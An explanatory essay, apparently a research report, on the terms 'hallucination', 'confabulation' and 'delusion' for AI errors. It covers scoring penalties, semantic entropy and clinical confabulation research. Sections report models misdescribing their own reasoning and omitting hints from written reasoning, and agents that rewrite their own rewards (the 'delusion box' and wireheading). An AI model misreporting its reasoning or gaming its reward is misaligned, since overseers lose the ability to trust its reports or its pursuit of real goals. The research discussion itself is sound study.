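Grounding can't fix some other errors. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials, and other companies' models did no better. The question contained everything needed to answer it, so an extra document would not have helped. The task is difficult because models work with tokens, which in this case might be D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason through problems in writing, reached the correct answer of one by spelling the word out and counting.

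### Paying models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the problem in plain terms and attributes much of it to tests that give no points for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher, so a developer who selects models by their scores will keep it.

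Their remedy is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence threshold stated in the question. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling −*pt* leaves *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when *p* is above the threshold *t*.

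With *t* = 0.75, for example, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. One that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% likely to be right would gain an average of 0.1 points by answering, although its instructions are to answer only above 75%.

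Some Indian entrance examinations have penalized wrong answers, as did the American SAT in earlier years, and hallucination researchers had already studied such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add the stated threshold, so that a model needn't infer how cautious to be, and propose putting the penalties into the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, including programming tests. They think a separate hallucination test would do little good if a dozen more prominent tests kept rewarding guesses.

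They argue for this from theory and do not train a model under the new rule. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* offers some indirect support. When its two models were told only to answer, they gave confident wrong answers under every wording and setting to 36% of the questions they had first got wrong. That share fell to 4% when an added instruction invited them to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Most of these questions moved into the group where the model expressed uncertainty at least once, which grew from 2% to 32%. Once was enough, so the change doesn't mean that the models became reliably cautious. But it suggests that much of the false confidence depended on the instructions in the prompt, which are far easier to provide than a library of documents.

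The invitation barely changed the share of errors that a different wording could fix, which was 62% before and 64% after. Giving the model a document or making it more cautious is not obviously the right remedy for these errors, because the model can already produce the answer.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share on which the model guessed instead of abstaining. The rate does not measure perception or faithfulness to a source.

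The rate measures wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 4. Its rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Another answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48, so its rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. The first model's rate is three times as high, although it gave half as many wrong answers. A model that abstained on every question would score 0% and be useless, so the rate needs to be reported with a measure of how much the model gets right.

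The firm uses the clinical name "hallucination" for its measure of the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues describe in plain terms. A developer could lower the rate by training a model to abstain more often, without connecting it to a document. A reader who took "hallucination" in its older sense of text unfaithful to a source would wrongly expect the model's text to match its sources more closely.

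### The psychiatrists' objections

Some of the strongest opposition to the word "hallucination" comes from medicine. Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and a co-author raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that the word is a misnomer, because AI has no senses and its errors arise from data and prompts, not from the absence of a stimulus. This is persuasive for chatbots but less so for Whisper, which makes more errors when there is no speech to transcribe. Philosophers who prefer the word "bullshit" also reject the comparison with perception because, they argue, a model is indifferent to the truth.

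The second objection, raised by Østergaard, is that the metaphor links machine errors to a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and so works against efforts to reduce stigma against patients. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), from the psychiatry department at the University of Florida, agree in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, calling the term inaccurate and stigmatising. They first proposed "AI confabulations", but a physician, Teva Brender, replied that this also makes software sound alive, so they now recommend "AI misinformation". They include an excerpt in which ChatGPT, asked for an accurate word, also suggests "misinformation", but this is weak evidence because ChatGPT itself makes the errors being named.

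Hatem and colleagues reject the word "hallucination" entirely, but their advice on the errors is familiar. They want clinicians to check a model's answers against reliable peer-reviewed sources and report mistakes, and developers to train models on more diverse and representative data. One editorial isn't enough to establish whether the word has influenced anyone, but it does show that people can recommend checking answers against sources without accepting the word.

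The editorial does not measure how the word affects public stigma toward patients. The harm is plausible, because news reports now use "hallucinating" to mean that a machine is making things up and should not be trusted, and regular readers might come to distrust a patient's account of hearing voices in the same way. Whether this effect exists, and how large it is, remains unknown. The question is also largely separate from whether the word misleads engineers, since the word could harm patients even if it had inspired grounding and grounding were the perfect remedy.

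Defenders of the word "hallucination" can reply that it is now a settled technical term, and that it no more refers to perception than a programmer's "bug" refers to insects. Researchers often use it this way. Kalai and colleagues use the word throughout, although they reject the comparison with perception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* considers the alternatives and keeps "hallucination" as its general term, because "confabulation" in its strict clinical sense would cover only one kind of error.

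Heydari and Alavi, writing in November 2026, call the term "hallucination" common but find no consensus on its definition or on whether it is appropriate. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* cites a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". A technical term can lose its original meaning once specialists share a new definition, but here they have several. Even a shared definition would do little about stigma, though it would answer the objection that the word is a misnomer, because patients and their families encounter the word in the news without the definition.

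## Confabulation and the remedy of checking what a model knows

Several clinicians who object to "hallucination" prefer "confabulation", which places the error in memory instead of perception. StatPearls, an online medical reference, defines confabulation, or "honest lying", as a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory without meaning to deceive. The entry also suggests that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memories. Some AI writers have adopted this hypothesis along with the word, but neurologists who tested it found that it explains only some cases.

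### False memories in the clinic

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day and had Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) severely damages memory but leaves most other abilities fairly intact. His IQ was 90, against an estimated 101 before the illness. In the early 2000s, he believed that the year was 1976 and that he was 42. He said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited every week. He also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job 30 years earlier. Kopelman attributes the confabulation to marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes.

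According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer in 1901 distinguished spontaneous confabulations from those that patients produce out of embarrassment, and Kopelman later revised the terms to "spontaneous" and "provoked". A provoked confabulation is a response to a question or memory test, while a spontaneous one occurs without prompting.

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had at some point acted on a confabulation. One 58-year-old woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she thought she had to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. To measure provoked confabulation, the researchers counted the false words patients added when recalling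 a list. Two of the six spontaneous confabulators added no more false words than healthy people do, while several patients who added a great many never acted on a false belief. Schnider and colleagues concluded that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders rather than different degrees of the same one.

A chatbot invents a citation in response to a prompt, so the error is closer to provoked confabulation. *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a 2023 academic blog post, finds both kinds in chatbots and classes the false details a model adds while elaborating an answer as spontaneous. Those details wouldn't qualify under the 1996 criterion, because the model doesn't act on them. An AI agent that booked a flight to a conference it had invented would fit the criterion better.

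### Three accounts of the cause

Schnider and colleagues tested the gap-filling account with 30 questions, half of them about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nobody has memories of such things, so a patient with a general urge to fill gaps should make up answers. On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. These differences could be due to chance, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, and two of them answered more fake questions than any healthy person did, so some patients may still have the urge.

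*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* goes further and calls the gap-filling account disconfirmed, on the grounds that confabulating patients don't invent answers wherever their memory fails. They tend to say "I don't know" when asked, for example, what they did on 13 March 1985. Kopelman's patient was an exception who confabulated unusually often on such questions about his own life.

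Berríos, a historian of psychiatry, objected in 1998 to the idea that patients confabulate in order to cover a gap in memory. If they know they are doing this, they are lying, and if they don't, it is hard to see in what sense they have a purpose, and nothing separates their confabulations from delusions. Berríos also pointed out that the way someone asks a question can make a confabulation more likely. Similarly, language models give far fewer confident wrong answers when their instructions allow them to say "I don't know".

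Another explanation is failed monitoring. People normally check a memory as they retrieve it, and in these patients the check fails. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, describe a version in which monitoring can fail either before awareness, when a wrong memory comes with a "feeling of rightness", or later, when the patient should verify the memory and doesn't.

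Schnider himself argues that spontaneous confabulators confuse past and present. His team showed patients a long series of pictures and asked which ones they had already seen in that series. An hour later the patients repeated the task with the same pictures and had to ignore the first round. Every picture was now familiar, so they could no longer use familiarity to pick out the repeats. Every spontaneous confabulator who took this test had a larger rise in false alarms than any of the other patients. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, attributes the ability they lack to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the base of the frontal lobes. In healthy people it signals within about 200 to 300 milliseconds that a memory doesn't belong to the present, before they have recognised what the memory is.

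This account applies to only a minority of the patients who confabulate in conversation, and Schnider accepts that gap filling explains some of the rest. In the 1996 study, patients who added more false words in memory tests also recalled more correct ones, so the errors may simply be a side effect of searching a poor memory widely.

The three accounts suggest different repairs for language models. If confabulation comes from an urge to fill gaps, developers should reward a model for leaving them empty. If it comes from failed monitoring, they should add or repair a check on each answer. If it comes from confusing past and present, they should attach dates to what the model learns. Dates might stop a model from naming a former prime minister as the current one, but they wouldn't stop it from inventing a court case.

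### Treating people who confabulate

When Triviño and colleagues planned their trial, they knew of only two published treatments for confabulation, each tried on a single patient. One patient learned to press a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, on the theory that better self-monitoring would also reduce his confabulations. The training did reduce them, after 51 sessions. The other patient recorded his confabulations in a diary, and therapists confronted him with the facts over 76 sessions.

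The trial itself involved 20 patients with brain injuries. Ten had nine sessions of treatment over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session a patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs from the patient's own life, and recalled them at once and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every error, showing the original items again so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction, and advised that "not answering is better than guessing". The tests before and after treatment used fresh items and no feedback, with these average scores:

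| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, so caution alone can't explain the fall in confabulations. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment and improved in the same way. But the trial was small and not randomised, and the therapist knew who was in which group. Only three patients took the follow-up test at three months, and their average had risen to 14.7 confabulations.

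The patients' general memory was still poor afterwards. Triviño and colleagues infer that the patients had kept the ability to check a memory but weren't using it, because no competing memory came up to make them doubt a wrong one. If language models also have unused ways of checking themselves, training might get models to use them. The patients gave more correct answers as they stopped inventing them, but models told to abstain have so far done less well, because some also refused questions they could have answered.

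### How the word reached AI

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that he preferred "confabulation" for chatbots' false statements, because human memory works that way too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the word in its generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, published in July 2024. The profile lists confabulation among twelve risks and defines it as confidently stated but false content, without mentioning memory. It suggests, among other actions, checking the sources and citations in a model's output. People who call the problem "hallucination" recommend the same check.

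In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception and that "confabulation" is a more accurate term to borrow. Vannacci also separates ordinary from delusional confabulation and expects the distinction to be useful in clinical settings. The distinction is difficult to make, since Berríos found that doctors had used "confabulation" both for the errors of people with memory loss and for fantastic stories told with conviction by people with psychosis. The letter's subtitle states that the choice of words shapes clinical trust, which is plausible but untested.

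Smith and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to derive a remedy from the word "confabulation". They note that confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, which leaves the left in charge. On the account they cite, the left hemisphere working alone is literal, attentive to detail and too optimistic about itself. They compare language models to it because the models retain vast amounts of information and confidently say false things. In this comparison, a human in the loop supplies the sense of context that the right hemisphere would have provided.

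However, the remedy came before the comparison with confabulation. Smith and colleagues cite human oversight as an existing approach to using AI in medicine and say that it "may be seen as" restoring the right hemisphere's functions. Doctors already had reasons to check a machine's advice that didn't depend on the idea of confabulation.

The anatomy also fits the analogy poorly. Schnider traces spontaneous confabulation to the orbitofrontal cortex and areas connected with it, and the cases he describes don't depend on the right hemisphere. Most of the patients in the 2017 trial did have damage on the right, but people with matching damage on the left often have severe language disorders, which would keep them from confabulating aloud. The clinical literature also treats supervision as a burden to reduce. Untreated patients need someone with them continuously, and the trial aimed to train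 patients to do more of their own checking so that they would need less supervision. Someone who applied the same approach to chatbots might therefore regard human oversight as a stopgap.

Smith and colleagues drew more on the brain when they predicted that developers would connect several specialised models in a structured way, much as the brain connects its regions. Developers now routinely run teams of AI agents, but dividing up work is an old idea in engineering, and there is no sign that developers took it from neuroanatomy.

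### Measuring whether a model's answers agree

The best-known method for detecting confabulations in AI is semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar and colleagues, brought it to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. It assumes that a model's answers to a repeated question will stay the same if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is making one up.

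The method first asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words. A second program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the method measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

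*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Suppose ten answers split by meaning into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0, because the only share is 1 and ln 1 = 0. If all ten have different meanings, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the maximum. The grouping matters because a model can phrase one fact in ten ways, and a measure that treated each phrasing as a separate answer would also give 2.30, even though all ten answers meant the same thing. Some versions of the method weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers.

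*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, divides the result by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The 5, 3 and 2 split scores about 0.45. A developer still has to choose the score above which the system warns the user or withholds the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording alone. It needed no labelled examples of errors, but it still rated many wrong answers as less uncertain than right ones.

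### A definition that suits the detector

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary". By arbitrary they mean that the answer depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick words. In their example, when a confabulating model is asked the same question several times about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception.

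This definition covers exactly the errors that make a model's answers disagree, which are the ones semantic entropy can detect. A model that answers "Toronto" all ten times when asked for the capital of Canada scores 0, the same as one that always answers "Ottawa". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have a good reason for excluding other errors, since errors with different causes may need different remedies. But arbitrariness isn't part of the clinical concept. Kopelman's patient kept returning to the 1970s, and the woman with the suitcase regularly became upset when staff told her that her children had grown up. Doctors would call both of them confabulators because they sincerely reported false memories, however consistent those memories were.

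The history also suggests that the word did not inspire the method. Kuhn and colleagues had presented semantic entropy a year earlier as a measure of uncertainty. SelfCheckGPT, another detector from 2023, also samples several answers and looks for contradictions, and it was presented as a way to detect hallucination. The term "confabulation" was applied later to the part of the problem that such methods could handle.

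In 2026 the meaning nearly reversed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reserves "confabulation" for errors that no rewording of the question will correct. If an equivalent prompt gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The errors of the sotorasib model, which sometimes answers correctly, are a standard case of confabulation under the 2024 definition but would be semantic illusions under the new one. The remedies differ too. After finding a confabulation in the 2024 sense, a user can ask again and compare the answers. In the 2026 sense, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't reach it, so it needs outside documents or retraining. Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, is an author of both papers, so the change can't be explained by two groups not knowing each other's work.

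### Later versions of the method

Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained a simple program, called a probe, to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), this avoids a five- to tenfold increase in computation. The same paper describes two refinements that drop the strict grouping. Kernel language entropy, from 2024, and a nearest-neighbour method by Nguyen and colleagues, from 2025, both take account of how far apart the answers are in meaning, so two nearly identical answers count as less of a disagreement than two unrelated ones.

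Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that strict grouping also depends on the order in which the program processes the answers. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups. It then uses Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a setting that controls how much rare meanings count. When that setting is 2, the formula for simple shares is −ln Σ *p*ₖ². The 5, 3 and 2 split then gives 0.97 nats, slightly less than before because the smaller groups carry less weight. Li and Du report steadier estimates than earlier methods, especially with few answers.

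*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) changes the model instead of the uncertainty measure, training the model to give more varied answers so that its uncertainty is easier to see.

All these methods, like the original, miss false answers that the model gives consistently, so those errors need a different remedy. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests the detector on individual claims, comparing each with 25 answers that the model had already given to the same prompt, and describes the detector's score as a function of the model's own probabilities alone. A score based only on those probabilities cannot show whether a consistent answer is true. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) cites a May 2026 position paper titled *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*.

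The share of errors that fall into the blind spot varies by model. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the step where each one settles on an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20% but still produced a wrong one. If further answers followed those odds, even a 20% probability would produce the right answer at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, and sampling could detect the disagreement. In the remaining cases, more than half for every model, the right answer had a probability below 20%, and sampling would reveal a problem only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

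### A familiar name and a missing fact

Semantic entropy uses a model's answers to infer whether it knows something. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked for the answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's current models. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, called features, and traced how some strengthen or weaken others.

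They found that when someone asks this model a question, features for declining to answer are active by default. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the refusal and the model answers. If it is about an invented person, such as Michael Batkin, the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

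The mechanism can also misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed to answer.

This is the closest AI counterpart to the failed-monitoring account, particularly to the early stage at which a wrong memory feels right. It also resembles Schnider's second round of pictures, where patients said yes to anything familiar. But the defaults are opposite. In Schnider's model, the brain treats a memory as current unless the orbitofrontal cortex signals otherwise, and patients confabulate when that signal is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless a familiar name suppresses the refusal, and it goes wrong when this happens too easily. A developer who applied the clinical account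 literally would try to add a check that the model already has, instead of making the existing one harder to suppress.

Other research suggests that models often contain information about their own limits that they don't use. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Slobodkin and colleagues (2023), who found signs that models internally represent a question as unanswerable even while making up an answer to it. Triviño's patients were similar in that they could check their memories but didn't.

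For questions answered from memory, "confabulation" describes the errors more closely than "hallucination" does. Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a name and whether it has the fact, and the errors occur when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. The remedy would be to make refusal depend on whether the model has the fact, not on whether it recognises the name. A plain description of the модel as using familiarity as a poor substitute for knowledge would suggest the same remedy. There is no evidence that the clinical word inspired the search for the mechanism. The Anthropic researchers discuss these errors as hallucination, and they found the mechanism by tracing features.

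### Invented explanations

Patients sometimes confabulate reasons as well as facts. When asked where she was, one woman in the 1996 study made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. Psychologists also use the word for healthy people who sincerely give a false account of why they did something, and AI researchers have borrowed this sense for models that misreport their own reasoning.

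In one example from Anthropic's 2025 research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two internal paths. One estimated the rough size of the total while the other worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which it had not used. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

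Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

The remedies for invented facts are of little use when a model misdescribes its own reasoning. No document records how a model added two numbers, so there is nothing to retrieve. A model that gives the same false explanation ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, so that measure would not flag the error. Researchers can instead distrust the self-report and test it, either by changing the input to see whether the answer changes or by examining the model's internal activity. The clinical comparison supports this approach, because patients who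 confabulate are sincere, and a doctor cannot judge from their sincerity whether they are right. But scientists would need to check a model's account of itself even if nobody had named the problem, and the hint experiment does this with an ordinary controlled comparison.

The treatment for patients would be hard to apply to models. It worked by showing patients the original items, so that they couldn't dispute the correction. To correct a model's explanation in the same way, a trainer would need a reliable record of what the model had computed, and researchers have such records only for small parts of its behaviour.

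### Confabulation as storytelling

In one case, the word "confabulation" does seem to have changed what people want to do about the errors. Sui, Duede and colleagues argue in *Confabulation* (2024) that developers shouldn't try to remove every false output, because people also confabulate to make sense of things, and telling a coherent story is a useful ability. They say the concept of confabulation, unlike hallucination, allows for this benefit. Berríos had similarly suggested that confabulation in people is a disorder of a storytelling capacity everyone has to some degree.

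To support the argument, Sui and colleagues used Reddit posts to train a program to recognise stories, then applied it to three collections of true and false dialogue. The program scores each text by the probability that it is a story. In the first collection, FaithDial, false responses averaged 0.62 and true ones 0.52. In the second, BEGIN, the averages were 0.66 and 0.56. In the third, HaluEval, they were closer, at 0.655 and 0.638.

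Differences between the collections weaken the conclusion. People wrote the original FaithDial responses, and BEGIN mixes human writing with the output of older models. HaluEval is the only collection whose false answers all come from ChatGPT, and its gap is about a sixth the size of the others. The results may therefore reflect how people embellish more than how language models do. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like responses tended to be more coherent, but this link explained almost none of the variation. They acknowledge that they can't say whether storytelling causes coherence and haven't tested whether it benefits users.

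They suggest that false outputs could be valuable in creative writing, finding new proteins and devising legal analogies. In these uses, people want something invented and will treat it as invented. The invented *Varghese* decision was also a coherent story, and its named judges and quoted precedents made it harder to recognise as false.

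## Delusion and the problem of confident error

Psychiatrists treat a delusion as a fault of belief rather than of perception or memory. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a definition quoted in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*. This clinical meaning applies directly to people who develop delusions while using chatbots. AI researchers have also used the word for at least four problems in machines that have little in common.

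### The clinical definition and its difficulties

A young woman with the Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead, agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she was doing both, but she still believed she was dead. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes her case and that of a woman who believed that a man loved her and was planning to propose. He told her on the phone that he didn't love her and could barely remember her, but she kept the belief.

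Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist who wrote *General Psychopathology*, listed three marks of a delusion: the patient holds it with extraordinary conviction, neither experience nor argument can shift it, and its content is impossible. Later writers often present this list as his definition, but Kiran and Chaudhury (2009) point out in *Understanding delusions* that Jaspers called these features merely external and thought a definition based on them was superficial. They imagine two politicians with opposing views, each completely certain, unmoved by argument and convinced that the other's position is impossible. Both politicians meet the criteria without being deluded.

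Jaspers looked instead at how a belief arises. In his account, we can understand how ordinary mistakes, and even the bleak convictions of a depressed person, develop from experience and mood. A true delusion comes to the patient directly, as a sudden sense of meaning that nobody can trace to anything earlier.

A delusion can be true. Jaspers's example was a jealous husband who is right that his wife is having an affair, but believes it for reasons unrelated to the affair. *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, a case report, describes a patient who for six years took expenses and changes of routine as signs of infidelity, was diagnosed with a delusion, and later turned out to be at least partly right. DSM-5 is inconsistent about whether a delusion must be false. Its short definition doesn't require it, but the longer one that Bortolotti and Miyazono quote begins "A false belief".

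Psychiatrists and philosophers also disagree about resistance to evidence. Bortolotti and Miyazono note that a patient's conviction can rise and fall, sometimes in response to a challenge, and that healthy people also cling to prejudices and flattering views of themselves. In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, Flores (2021) argues against the standard view that delusions don't respond to evidence. *The paradox of delusions* observes that researchers describe deluded people both as unmoved by evidence and as swayed by too little of it. Still, resistance to evidence appears in both DSM-5 definitions and in Jaspers's list, so it is the most reasonable feature to look for in a machine.

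### An agent that controls its own inputs

In AI research, an agent is a program that chooses actions and receives observations in return. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered what an agent would do if it could rewrite its observations before they reached it. They called any mechanism that allows this a delusion box, and compared four idealised agents that had access to one.

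One is a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with the agent's other observations, so the agent can program the box to report 1 at every step. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability *p*, and expects an average reward of *r* in a world that has a box it doesn't use. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

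*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent starts cheating by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

A goal-seeking agent programs the box to show it the observations that count as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores points for guessing its next observation, feeds itself a sequence that is easy to guess. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it values observations that it can't predict and learns little from a box that it programmed itself.

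An agent uses the box because it has correctly concluded that the box is there, so none of this requires a false belief. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a drug user, but add that the agent, unlike a person, can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do cut themselves off from that information, which is closer to the human case.

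*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. Other researchers call the problem wireheading. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), that name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses both names, and applies "self-delusion" to the function that turns the true reward into the one the agent sees. The 2025 paper proposes designing systems in which agents can't control their reward signals. Designers could arrive at this remedy from either name, or from a diagram of where the reward enters the program.

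### Estimates that contradict each other

In Q-learning, a program learns through trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the best action in the next situation. The program can store every estimate separately in a small problem, but in a large one it computes them with a formula or neural network of limited flexibility, and there may be no setting that picks the best action in every situation.

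Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, identified an error in Q-learning that they call delusional bias. The program updates its estimates as if it could make the best choice at every later step, although no single setting of the formula that produces those estimates allows all those choices together.

The example has four positions in a row. The program starts at the first and can advance or stop. Stopping at the first position gives a reward of 0.3 and a one-in-ten chance of jumping to the fourth, while advancing from the fourth gives a reward of 2. Advancing every time would therefore give a total reward of 2, but the formula in the example doesn't let the program advance at both the second and third positions. The program's best option is to stop at the first position and advance if it lands on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.3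 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning does worse. A high estimate for advancing at the second position depends on advancing at the third, but each update that favours one makes the other less likely. The program settles on a compromise in which it stops at both the first and fourth positions, and earns 0.3. More data and computing power don't solve the problem.

The remedy is for the program to record which later choices each estimate assumes, and to discard any estimate whose assumptions can't all be true at once. Full records are impractical for large problems, so *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) added a penalty that discourages inconsistent choices and a limited search through the alternatives. These additions improved scores on a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically.

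Patients can be inconsistent too. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention a man who said the nurses were trying to poison him but ate the food they brought. However, none of the clinical definitions classes a belief as a delusion because it is inconsistent, and the error in Q-learning arises without any contrary evidence for the program to reject.

### A model that takes its own choice as evidence

Suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors, with equal chances, and an informed expert picks the right door 90% of the time. A model has learned from recordings of the expert. When it sees the expert pick the left door, it should conclude that the prize is probably there:

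P(left | expert picks left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the model plays by itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a door at random, in this case the left one. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, its probability for the left door rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But the pick is no evidence of where the prize is, since a random pick of the other door would have raised that door's probability to 0.9 instead.

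The remedy is to treat the pick as an intervention, an event that the model caused without knowing where the prize was. Statisticians write this as do(pick left). The chance of a random pick, *q*, is the same wherever the prize is, so it cancels:

P(left | do(pick left)) = (0.5 × *q*) / (0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × *q*) = 0.5

The model's probability stays at 0.5 until it opens the door, and what it finds there is real evidence. The example is adapted from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which uses two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who is always right. Their model becomes completely certain after a random pick, an error they call a self-delusion.

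They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, while the expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that treated its own choices as the expert's settled on a wrong arm twice, in one case pulling it 19 times. A model that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms over three runs and ended up mostly on the best one.

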